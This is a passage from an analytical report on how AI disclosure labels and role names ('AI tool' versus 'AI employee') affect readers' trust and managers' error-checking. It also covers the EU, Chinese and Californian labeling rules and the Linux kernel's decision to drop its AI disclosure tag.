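The difference between "AI-influenced" and "AI-generated" was 1.18 points among people who could recall the label. If 80 percent of readers noticed the label, the average difference across all readers would be 0.94 points, but if only 26 percent noticed it, the difference would be 0.31. Moving a label could therefore change its average effect more than replacing "generated" with "assisted".

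In the first Trusting News experiment, fewer people noticed the bare AI label than the detailed ones. The formula implies that this should have made the bare label look less harmful on average, but confidence in the outlet was still lower with it than with the detailed labels. The advantage of detail was therefore probably larger among people who noticed their label than the averages suggest.

Even people who have just spent time with a labeled page may not remember what it told them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California. It was illustrated with either a news agency's photograph or a very similar AI image, each with or without a line stating its origin. They then offered participants the outlet's newsletter and asked whether the image had been AI-generated:

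| Image | Thought it was AI | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of those who saw the labeled AI image said it was not AI-generated, although the caption named the program that had made it. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had time to read the caption. Many may have skipped it, or read it and forgotten.

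Demand for the newsletter did not differ detectably between the four versions. It was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI, whether or not they were right. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. But even if the belief does reduce demand by 10 points, the label on the AI image raised the share of people who held it by only 5.8 points, from 45.8 to 51.6 percent. The expected drop in demand is then about 0.6 points, far too small for the study to detect. A label can therefore have almost no average effect on demand, even if the belief it is meant to create has a substantial effect, because it changes few people's beliefs.

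Akpinar and colleagues found that belief played a similar role among readers with expertise in machine learning. These readers' guesses about whether an AI had written a research abstract influenced how they rated it, although the guesses were unreliable. One participant in the British study read the caption on the AI image and concluded that the whole article was AI-generated too.

### Which outcome, which comparison and which topic

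The results look less contradictory when the differences are expressed as percentages of each scale's range:

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-influenced" vs. "AI-generated" (Merle and colleagues) | Belief in the message | 20% |
| "AI-assisted" vs. "AI-generated" (Merle and colleagues) | Belief in the message | 9% |
| No label vs. ChatGPT label (Wang and colleagues) | Perceived accuracy | 4% |
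| No label vs. ChatGPT label (Wang and colleagues) | Support for the policy | under 1% |
| No label vs. "expert AI model" (Gallegos and colleagues) | Perceived accuracy | under 1% |
| No label vs. "expert AI model" (Gallegos and colleagues) | Gain in agreement | under 1% |

The wording of a label most clearly affects how accurate or believable people say a text is. In the larger studies, it has almost no effect on what people think about the subject or whether they sign up for a newsletter. An honest label is therefore unlikely to make a publisher's articles much less persuasive, or to help regulators protect people from persuasive AI text.

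Surprisingly, two AI labels differed more from each other than an AI label differed from no label. The design of the fashion study would enlarge the gap. Its label was next to the headline, a footnote defined the label and listed the alternatives, and the analysis left out people who had forgotten it. The British label came at the end of the article, and the survey counted everyone. In ordinary use, the difference between "assisted" and "generated" is therefore probably well below 9 percent of the scale. It should be largest where readers know what the words mean and believe that the publisher chose them carefully.

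It is unclear how a story's topic changes the effect of a label's wording. The largest effect of wording came from a story about clothes, and in the laboratory study detailed disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not political ones. However, Prajod and colleagues also review earlier work in which the label "AI-generated" made people less willing to share political news but not other news. No study here randomly assigned the same label wordings to both kinds of story in a large sample.

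Unlike readers of these other texts, readers of a budget memo can check it against the accounts. If the label "AI-generated" made a council member 10 percent less confident in the $1.2 million figure, the parks would still be short of money unless her doubt led her to check it.

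## Whether role names change how carefully people check the work

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether a role label changes how many mistakes people find. They gave several hundred managers documents with planted errors and varied whether an AI "tool" or an AI "employee" had supposedly done the work. Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to how many errors they found. It did make a difference among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.)

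### Alex, ALEX-3 and an AI tool

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their company's leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent said AI agents appeared on the company's organization or workflow charts. One executive called an AI with a job description and performance targets "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

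About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 813 had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budget documents for the finance managers. Everyone in the same field got the same documents with the same planted errors. Only the introduction differed, and the researchers assigned it at random. For finance managers, the three versions were:

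- **AI tool.** The manager had recently started using an AI tool and had used it to draft the documents.
- **AI employee.** "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and was on the department's organization chart.
- **Human employee.** Alex had drafted them. Alex had the same position and the same six months on the team, and came from a similar job elsewhere.

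The two AI versions differ in more than the role name. In the first, the manager uses the AI to draft the documents (instrument wording), while in the second, ALEX-3 drafts them (agentive wording). The second version also gives the AI a name and six months of service, whereas in the first the manager has only just started using it. A manager could reasonably assume that a system still in place after six months works fairly well, which would be an information effect. The experiment therefore tests a whole way of presenting an AI, much as companies do it, and can't isolate the effect of the word "employee".

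### No difference on average

Managers in the AI-tool group found 41 percent of the planted errors. The AI-employee and human-employee groups each found 0.3 percentage points fewer. For the AI-employee group, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 4 points fewer to 4 points more. Calling the AI an employee had no significant average effect on the other main outcomes either.

Wiles and colleagues then split the managers by whether their companies had AI agents on their charts. The table gives the effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool", in percentage points:

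| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on charts | AI agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for a second reviewer | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

None of the effects in the first two columns is statistically significant. The average for errors is close to zero partly because the two kinds of company pull in opposite directions. With 23 percent of managers in companies with AI agents on their charts,

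0.77 × 1.5 + 0.23 × (−7.1) ≈ −0.5,

which is about what the researchers measured across everyone.

### What a 16 percent drop means in errors

The paper's headline figure for the subgroup is a 16 percent drop in "error catching". This refers to the F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager finds, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors. The formula is

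F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A manager who flags five passages, four of them correctly, in documents with ten errors has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.53. In companies with AI agents on their charts, the AI-employee label lowered the average F1 score by 0.069, or 16 percent, from 0.44 in the tool group.

Error detection, which is the same as recall, fell slightly more. The tool group in these companies found 37 percent of the errors, so a drop of 7.1 percentage points leaves 30 percent, or 19 percent fewer errors found. The researchers don't report how many errors they planted. If a manager's documents contained 20, the label would reduce the average number found from 7.4 to 6.0.

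Precision, the share of flags that marked real errors, also fell, from 70 percent in the tool group to about 62 percent in the AI-employee group. For every 100 planted errors, the tool group raised roughly 53 flags, 37 of them on real errors, and the AI-employee group raised roughly 48, 30 of them on real errors. The drop in precision is less certain, though, because it didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of company.

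These managers missed 63 percent of the errors even when the AI was labeled a "tool", and somewhat more when it wasn't. They were working under time pressure, but most of them review other people's work several times a week.

### How far to trust the subgroup

The drop in error detection was measured in few people. Wiles and colleagues don't report how many managers in each group belonged to the subgroup, but 23 percent of the 261 managers in the tool group is about 60, and the same share of the 274 in the AI-employee group is 63. About one in eight managers overall had no usable review to score, which leaves roughly 55 in each group.

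The researchers tested whether the label's effect differed between companies with AI agents on their charts and those without, a test that many studies of subgroups neglect. The effect on recall was 8.6 points worse in companies with AI agents on their charts (p ≈ 0.03), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. The corresponding difference for second reviewers was 25 points, with much stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.004). The differences for accountability just missed the usual standard for significance (p ≈ 0.06 for the manager's share and 0.07 for the AI's).

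A p-value of 0.03 is stronger evidence if the researchers planned this split in advance. They registered the experiment in January 2026, before it began. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three descriptions, the main outcomes and a target of about 260 people per group. It doesn't mention organization charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The researchers balanced the random assignment by field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI at work, but not by whether the company had AI agents on its chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a newsletter article about a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) writes that this split was not the primary one the researchers registered.

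The paper also reports splits by daily AI use, technology companies and company size. With four independent splits and no real effects, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The result for errors could plausibly be due to chance, but the result for second reviewers is harder to dismiss. It also helps that managers had answered the question about charts in the earlier survey, so the label can't have influenced their answers.

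The headline estimate is also less certain than it appears, because of how the researchers calculated the baseline. They assumed that describing Alex as a human employee had the same effect in both kinds of company. The baseline for companies with AI agents therefore draws partly on managers who reviewed the human Alex's work, and those managers did rather well. A direct comparison of the AI-employee and tool groups in these companies, calculated from the published coefficients, gives a drop of about 5 points in errors found, from 37 to 32 percent, before any adjustment for the managers' skill. The shifts in accountability shrink to about 5 points less for the manager and 5 to 6 points more for the AI. The assumption is hard to defend for the AI's share of accountability, because managers who were told a human did the work had no AI to hold accountable.

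Even if the effect is real, the charts may not be what causes it. Companies with AI agents on their charts differ from others in many ways:

| | No AI agents on charts | AI agents on charts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 employees | 17% | 31% |
| Leaders present AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| Direct manager encourages AI use | 53% | 71% |
| Respondent is a manager, not a director or executive | 30% | 43% |

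Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, the technology industry or daily AI use reproduced the pattern, but they don't report the same test for seniority. Lower-ranking managers may find it easier to pass a decision on to someone else, whatever their company's organizational chart looks like. The random assignment shows how the label affected managers in these companies, but adding an AI to a different company's chart might not have the same effect.

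### Where the 18 percent came from

Many people will have heard a different figure from this experiment. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by BCG, the consulting firm where Wiles's co-authors work, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when an AI appeared as an employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) gives the same figure, and O’Donnell (2026) repeated it in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* for MIT Technology Review.

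None of them explains where the 18 percent comes from. It may be recall from a slightly different version of the analysis, since the March draft implies 19 percent for recall and gives 16 percent for F1. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* still reports 16 percent for a version published in July, while Heil describes a later version with 17 percent. These differences are too small to matter much for an estimate based on about 110 people.

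A much bigger problem is that all three accounts with the 18 percent figure omit that it applies only to managers at companies with AI agents on their org charts. Most managers in the experiment worked at companies without them and, if anything, found slightly more errors with the "AI employee" label. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also describes the drop as if it applied to everyone. By contrast, The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a republished New York Times article, and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, report that the label made little difference overall.

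Rogelberg also writes that people in the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs to AI. That effect does not appear in the March draft, where about 21 percent of the tool group worried about their job security and the AI-employee label changed this by less than 1 point. In the survey, job worries were more common where company leaders presented AI as an employee, but that is a correlation. Harris-Watson suspects that people resist the word "teammate" because it makes them feel threatened, though a much more elaborate description of an AI colleague did not make these managers feel less secure.

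### Whose mistake it would be

Wiles and colleagues attribute the drop to whose work the manager thinks it is. Someone who drafts a budget with a tool treats the result as her own, as she would with a spreadsheet, and expects to verify it before signing. An employee's draft is someone else's work, and the employee seems to be responsible for it. Wiles told HCAMag that if a company starts calling its spreadsheet Steve, people there may eventually think that Steve made the mistake. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that people at their company already ask why "Kevin" made a mistake when its AI agent gets something wrong.

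This can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex was an employee too. If managers simply left an employee's work to the employee, they should have checked Alex's drafts less than the tool's. But in companies with AI agents on their charts, managers found about 5 points more errors in Alex's drafts, although that difference is uncertain. Wiles's explanation, in The Star, is that people who manage humans tend to feel that a subordinate's mistake is "on me". If so, managers would feel responsible for a tool's output and a human subordinate's work, but less responsible for an AI employee's.

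The accountability ratings only partly fit this account. Managers in these companies assigned themselves 51 percent of the accountability for documents from a tool and, by the paper's estimate, about 42 percent for documents from ALEX-3. They still held themselves more accountable than anyone else. The researchers also asked about accountability after the review, so a manager who suspected that she had missed a lot could have shifted accountability to the AI. In that case, poor checking would have reduced her sense of responsibility, rather than the reverse.

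Another possible explanation is that managers trust ALEX-3 more because they assume their company wouldn't give them a bad AI employee, as Wiles also suggested to HCAMag. Two findings count against this. Managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work were no more confident in signing off the documents, and in companies with AI agents on their org charts they asked for a second reviewer more often, which people don't usually do when they trust a draft. Calling an AI a "teammate" rather than a "tool" also makes it seem slightly more like an agent. This could contribute too, but Wiles and colleagues didn't measure perceived agency.

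A better test of the explanation would be to tell half of the managers that they personally answer for everything ALEX-3 produces. If they then found as many errors as the tool group, a weaker sense of responsibility would be the likely cause. The researchers recommend that companies give every AI agent a human owner in this way, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

All this concerns people who sign off on an AI's work inside an organization, such as the analyst in the parks department. If her department had listed the AI on its organization chart as "ALEX-3", the name might have led her to skim the draft even faster, long before a council member read the line at the foot of the memo.

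### A second reviewer

The increase in requests for a second reviewer may partly reflect good judgment, although co-author Matthew Kropp described it to Rogelberg as pure buck-passing. When requesting a second review had no penalty, nearly everyone wanted one (98 percent of the tool group in companies without AI agents on their charts). The researchers therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had found less than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more.

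Most managers had found less than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice. In companies with AI agents on their organization charts, half of the managers who saw the AI described as a tool asked for help. Calling it an AI employee raised that share by 22 percentage points, or 44 percent. The managers in these companies who saw the employee label checked less well, but they were more likely to ask for help when they needed it, and their choices matched their actual performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

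Whether the second review makes up for the weaker first one is unknown, because the experiment ended before anyone carried it out. As an illustration, suppose the documents contain 100 errors and every second reviewer finds 37 percent of those that remain. The total number found is then

AI tool: 37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 63 ≈ 49

AI employee: 30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 70 ≈ 49.

The company would catch the same number of errors with either label, but it would need nearly 50 percent more second reviews. If second reviewers also checked less carefully because ALEX-3 had done the work, and found only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the second total would be 45. The researchers, quoted by Heil, add a less flattering reason to ask for another review: it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

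### When the choice is between "human" and "AI"

Most research on checking compares AI with people instead of comparing two names for AI, and much of it concerns over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output. One possible cause is automation bias, which Hazra and colleagues describe as a tendency to trust automated output too much, often as a shortcut to save mental effort. It can lead the analyst to make an error of commission, by accepting the AI's wrong figure, or an error of omission, by not noticing that the AI left out the cost of a new roof. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even when an algorithm does at least as well.

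Someone who misses an AI's mistake has relied on the AI too much, but this is evidence of automation bias only if they would have caught the same mistake in a person's work. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that makes this comparison. Its 385 participants reviewed changes to a program and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The experiment varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

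The label had no detectable effect on whether participants accepted incorrect revisions or rejected correct ones. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, because it was harder to judge, and this effect didn't detectably depend on the label. One experiment doesn't prove that the label never matters, but the managers also found, on average, almost the same share of errors in the human Alex's documents as in the AI tool's.

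The abstract-editing study by Hazra and colleagues did find that labels changed how much people edited. Participants were researchers with an incentive to get their abstract accepted, and half of them were told whether an AI or a human had written it. Those who didn't know made more edits to human-written abstracts than to AI-written ones, partly because they found the AI's prose more readable. The group that knew edited both kinds about equally.

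This was mainly because people edited less when they knew that a human had written the abstract. In the paper's example about 3D modeling software, the edit distance, which counts the changes between two texts, was 300 without a label and 100 with one for the human-written version, compared with 99 and 120 for the AI-generated version. One example can't establish the size of the effect, but the difference is in the same direction as the overall result. People may have been reluctant to rewrite a colleague's work, and Hazra and colleagues describe the changes as mostly social adjustments.

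In interviews, the participants said they felt more accountable for an abstract when they knew its source, whether that was an AI or a person. A label can therefore strengthen a sense of responsibility as well as weaken it. These researchers were preparing an abstract for submission, so improving it was their job, while managers with an AI subordinate could see improving its draft as somebody else's job.

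Editing is also different from checking, because an author can rewrite every sentence of an abstract and leave a false result in place. The study had no planted errors for authors to catch. Reviewers were more likely to accept abstracts with careful stylistic edits, which suggests that the edits improved the writing, but nobody tested whether they made the abstracts more accurate.

These studies can't show what happens when the label changes from "tool" to "employee". "Human" and "AI" give the reader different information about who did the work, and people may expect different kinds of mistakes from each. "AI tool" and "AI employee" both describe a machine, so automation bias alone can't explain why managers would check the work of one less carefully than the other. Changing "tool" to "employee" changes the reader's position from using software to supervising a subordinate. The code review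 experiment tested a different pair of words, so it doesn't show that labels like "AI employee" are harmless.

### Feeling careful and finding the mistake

How carefully people say they check doesn't closely match how many errors they find. In the survey, managers at companies with AI agents on their organization charts were more likely than others to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66 against 59 percent). In the experiment, they were the ones who found fewer errors when the AI was called an "employee". Even when it was called a "tool", they found 37 percent of the errors, compared with 42 percent among managers at other companies.

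Wiles and colleagues also asked managers how much knowing the source had affected their review of the documents. The tool group's average answer was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many managers believed it had. Yet the three groups found almost the same share of errors, and about a quarter of the tool group couldn't correctly say afterward who had drafted the documents. Some managers may have read differently without finding more errors, and others may have given the answer that a careful manager ought to give.

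*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how attentive someone feels, behavioral oversight is what they visibly do, and effective oversight is whether their checking could reveal the problem. The researchers recorded the gaze, heart activity, and keyboard and mouse use of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a visible check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks.

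Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code, but too generally to expose the fault, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. All of them worked with an AI agent, and the study didn't vary the agent's label, so it can't show whether labels affect checking. It does show why a record of activity can mislead. In the laboratory study of news disclosures, for instance, readers looked up sources slightly more often after a disclosure, but looking up a source is not the same as finding an error in the article.

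Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One checked the AI's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Such experience probably affects checking more than a role label does. It could also help explain the managers' results, since people in companies with AI agents on their org charts may have seen those agents get routine work right for months.

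The $1.2 million figure in the parks memo is a silent defect, because nothing on the page shows that it is wrong. A council member could read the memo twice, feel she had been thorough, and still miss the mistake because she never opened last year's accounts.

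## What disclosure rules ask people to say, and what they should ask

The analyst could help the council most by saying that nobody compared the draft with last year's accounts. Laws on AI labels mostly require only a statement that AI produced the content. Some software projects ask for more detail, but Linux developers found in 2026 that few people supply even one line.

### Labels required by law

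Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to label deepfakes, and also text that AI has generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Makers of AI systems must add marks that software can read. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties began on August 2, 2026, with a transition period until December 2 for systems already on the market.

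The voluntary code of practice covers the label in more detail. Its first draft would have made publishers choose between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final version dropped that requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields. It offers three optional icons instead: one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one with a second, interactive layer for details. Publishers can also use an equivalent label, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May.

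Without separate categories for "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" work, readers lose a distinction many of them care about. But in the fashion-story experiment, people believed a message labeled "AI-assisted" more than one labeled "AI-generated", so publishers would have had a reason to label AI-generated work "AI-assisted".

Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026) describes the labeling duty for text as covering content that has had no human review or editorial control. Readers therefore can't tell whether an unlabeled article contains no AI text or AI text that an editor has reviewed. Exempting reviewed text gives publishers a good reason to review what their software writes, but also a reason to count a quick look as a review. If the parks memo came under the Act, the department could argue that the analyst had reviewed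 it, since she rewrote the opening and skimmed the rest.

China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels that combine a word for AI with "generated" or "synthesized", so publishers can't substitute milder wording. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to offer a visible "AI-generated" label for images, video and audio, and to add hidden data that identifies the provider. The act doesn't cover text, so it would not affect the memo. None of these labels names a person who is accountable for the content.

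Newsrooms and websites have their own conventions. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material, an instruction that covers checking but not wording. The fan-fiction site AO3 has a "Created Using Generative AI" tag, and the publishing platform Medium limits the reach and earnings of undisclosed AI writing, as Fang and colleagues report. They also cite a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people in which 94 percent wanted journalists to disclose AI use.

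### The Linux kernel drops its AI tag

Programmers record each change to a program as a "commit", with a message that can end in standard lines such as "Co-authored-by" or "Assisted-by". PeskyPotato (2026) points out in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* that both lines existed long before AI coding tools. "Co-authored-by" credits the AI in the same way as a human contributor, while "Assisted-by" leaves the human as the author. A reader can't tell from either line whether the AI designed the whole change or wrote a few tests for it.

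In early 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. The first version of their *AI Coding Assistants* required the tag to include the model's name and version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that model names gave AI companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. The developers adopted the shorter tag.

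Many reviewers wanted to know what the AI had done. Stoakes (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes Laurent Pinchart's suggestion to add a comment such as "generate some test cases". Konstantin Ryabitsev had been listing tasks in brackets, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". In another message, a developer asked how much help the tag should cover. Someone might have had a model write the entire change from one prompt, or reviewed the model's work carefully.

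The Linux kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the AI disclosure tag at a meeting in Prague on October 8. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10 percent, carried the tag. One developer at the meeting guessed that 90 percent of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use partly because they feared a backlash. Their fear had some basis, since PeskyPotato uses such tags to avoid projects that depend heavily on AI.

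With so few tags, a missing tag tells a reviewer very little. If u is the share of changes made with AI, t is the share with a tag, and every tag is true, then

P(AI | no tag) = (u − t) / (1 − t).

Suppose AI helped with 60 percent of changes, an invented figure. If 10 percent of all changes are tagged as AI-assisted, the chance that AI helped with an untagged change is 0.50/0.90, or 56 percent, compared with the 60 percent a reviewer would have guessed without knowing about the tag.

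The current Linux kernel document no longer mentions the tag. It still forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a human certifies that they have the right to submit the code. That person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result, and to include the prompts or a summary of them.

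A longer explanation is much more informative than a tag, but people who left out one line may also leave out a paragraph. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the meeting that the project should enforce the tag or drop it. The same choice may come up with longer explanations.

| Rule or convention | What readers learn about the AI's part | Does it name an answerable human? |
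|---|---|---|
| EU icons | AI generated or modified the content; the basic icon can add details | No |
| China's visible label | AI generated or synthesized the content | No |
| California's visible label | AI generated the image, video or audio | No |
| "Co-authored-by" with an AI's name | The AI contributed something substantial | Not in that line |
| "Assisted-by: LLM" | A language model helped somehow | Not in that line, but the sign-off does |
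| Kernel guidelines | Tools, prompts, affected parts and tests | Yes, through the sign-off |
| Medical journals' disclosure rules | The tool and its purpose | Yes, the authors |

### When readers and writers want a disclosure

Any rule also has to settle when people must disclose, and writers are poor judges of that. When Fang and colleagues asked people whether a disclosure was necessary, the odds of a yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 80 percent lower from the writer's point of view than from the reader's. But this figure applies only when the writer let the AI take the lead. The published model gives the gap between writers and readers as

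difference in log odds = −1.593 + 1.547 × steered,

where "steered" is 1 if the writer deliberately directed the AI and 0 if not, and the other features of the writing process stay at their low settings. When the writer steered the AI, the gap is only −0.046, which is practically nothing.

Suppose 80 percent of readers wanted a disclosure when the AI took the lead. The model then implies these percentages:

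| | AI took the lead | Writer steered the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who want disclosure | 80% | 54% |
| Writers who want disclosure | 45% | 53% |

Readers clearly react to who was in charge. The shift among writers, from 45 to 53 percent, could be chance, judging by the published standard errors. So writers may ignore a fact that matters a great deal to readers, rather than hold the opposite view.

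Participants' answers did not detectably differ by whether the text was meant to inform, to entertain or to help readers evaluate the writer. This weakly supports rules based on how the AI contributed rather than on the type of document. But participants were only giving opinions about imaginary cases, and a reader who calls a disclosure necessary may not use it. How much participants valued honesty and transparency also predicted their answers very strongly.

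A rule that lets writers decide whether disclosure is necessary would therefore miss many of the cases readers care about most. It would be better to ask writers about facts, such as whether the final version includes AI text with few changes. Including such text raised the odds that readers would call disclosure necessary by a factor of about 2.6, and the effect was not detectably different among writers.

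### Is "tool" still an accurate word?

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that people should call AI a tool. She says an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, and that current machines can't do these things. She also rejects "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners who can bear comparable responsibility. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, supports this view with a political argument that the more people humanize AI systems, the more easily the companies that build them can dodge responsibility.

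Evidence is mixed on whether readers react as Wasserziehr's argument predicts. In the experiment on AI art, people held the technologist who built the system *more* responsible when the AI seemed like an agent, and the finding that people blamed a medical AI's maker less is doubtful. Agent language may help the AI's users more than its makers. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on how readers react. A company that writes "the AI made a mistake" leaves out who built the system, who deployed it and who failed to check it, and that omission is a fault in the statement even if it misleads nobody.

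Margaryan quotes the opposite view from the historian Yuval Harari, who holds that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The best argument for this side is that calling AI a tool can mislead readers about how much it did. The kernel developers' instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs tell the assistant to locate a bug, try to reproduce it, write a fix, build and test the fix, try another if it fails, write up the change and identify who should receive it. A human then reviews the result and sends it. "I used an AI tool" would be a true description of all this, but most readers would imagine the AI doing much less. With the minimum spanning tree algorithm, the same phrase would have hidden where the main ideas came from.

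Defenders of the word "tool" can reply that tools may be complicated. An autopilot flies a plane for hours, and the airline is still responsible for the flight. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made a similar comparison when Pinchart argued for keeping some form of disclosure. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he sarcastically proposed banning compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, so that developers would have to prove they understood their work. In his view, it matters whether developers understand what they submit, not which tools they used.

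That answer works well for responsibility but less well for disclosure. Reviewers don't ask who compiled a program because compilers rarely introduce errors. Under the kernel's own guidelines, contributors should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of their submission a tool generated, and reviewers can only apply that scrutiny if they know the amount.

The other side also argues that describing what a system did doesn't excuse the people behind it, just as saying "the dog bit the postman" doesn't excuse the dog's owner. The kernel document, for example, sets out a nine-step procedure for an AI and, on the same page, makes the human submitter fully responsible.

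In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose "agentic tool" as a compromise term for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The term separates the ability to carry out a task from having intentions or bearing responsibility, the distinction over which the two sides misunderstand each other. But it would be little help at the foot of the parks memo, because a council member still wouldn't know whether the system had produced the figures.

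Freire and colleagues' more general advice, to describe the specific capacities of AI systems, is more useful here. "A language model drafted this memo, including the figures" is accurate whether or not AI is an agent in any deeper sense. Making the model the subject could shift a little blame to it, but the effect of grammar on blame for AI looks small and uncertain, and the writer can add a second sentence stating who is responsible.

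### Describe the task

Of the rules an organization could adopt, requiring people to state what the AI did has the strongest experimental support. In the Japanese study, readers trusted authors less the more the AI had written. The Zurich researchers think that people took a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that an AI had written everything by itself. The experiment by Fang and colleagues shows that readers also care who took the lead. These results are evidence that such details matter to readers and that short labels convey them badly. Nobody has tested whether readers judge the work better or find more mistakes when they get a task description instead of a label, so that benefit is an inference.

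The rule needs a threshold, or people will have to report even corrected punctuation. The kernel guidelines set a sensible one, exempting spelling and grammar fixes, the completion of common phrases in code, and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. They apply once a tool has created a meaningful amount of the content, and they recommend disclosure in doubtful cases. They also cover changelogs that AI wrote or translated, even if a human wrote all the code.

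Writers also need an example to copy. Many policies require disclosure without explaining what it should look like, and Fang and colleagues recommend templates. A template for the memo could have the writer state which parts the AI drafted, what material it worked from and whether it produced any of the numbers. Most council members would have no use for the model's name, but it could go in the department's records, where it might help someone investigate a fault.

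### Describe the check

"Reviewed by a human" is easy to write and hard to disprove, because the analyst could honestly write it after skimming the draft. Someone else can test a claim like "I compared every total with last year's accounts", and an error in the maintenance bill would show that it was false.

The experiments support part of the case for this rule. They show that people can feel careful and still miss errors, and that a general check often fails to expose a hidden fault. No experiment has tested whether having to describe a check makes people check better. It seems likely, because an analyst who must write either "I compared the totals with the accounts" or "nobody compared the totals with the accounts" may well decide to open the accounts. Most of the benefit would then come before anyone reads the disclosure. But a detailed description of the checking could also reassure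 council members so much that they check less themselves, and that is untested too.

A disclosure rule should require people to say what they did not check. The Linux kernel's instructions tell AI assistants to state explicitly if they could not build or test a fix, because maintainers were losing too much time on unverified reports. People should also disclose whether a person or an AI did the checking, because a reader who sees only the word "reviewed" will probably imagine a person. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project now runs several AI models on each proposed change to catch mistakes.

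### Name someone who answers for the work

The case for naming an accountable person is mainly ethical. Someone who loses money because of a wrong figure should be able to find a person who has to explain it and can put it right, and an AI can't meaningfully do either. This would be true even if naming a person had no effect on blame or error detection. Wiles and colleagues recommend a human owner for every AI agent, but they didn't test whether this would improve checking.

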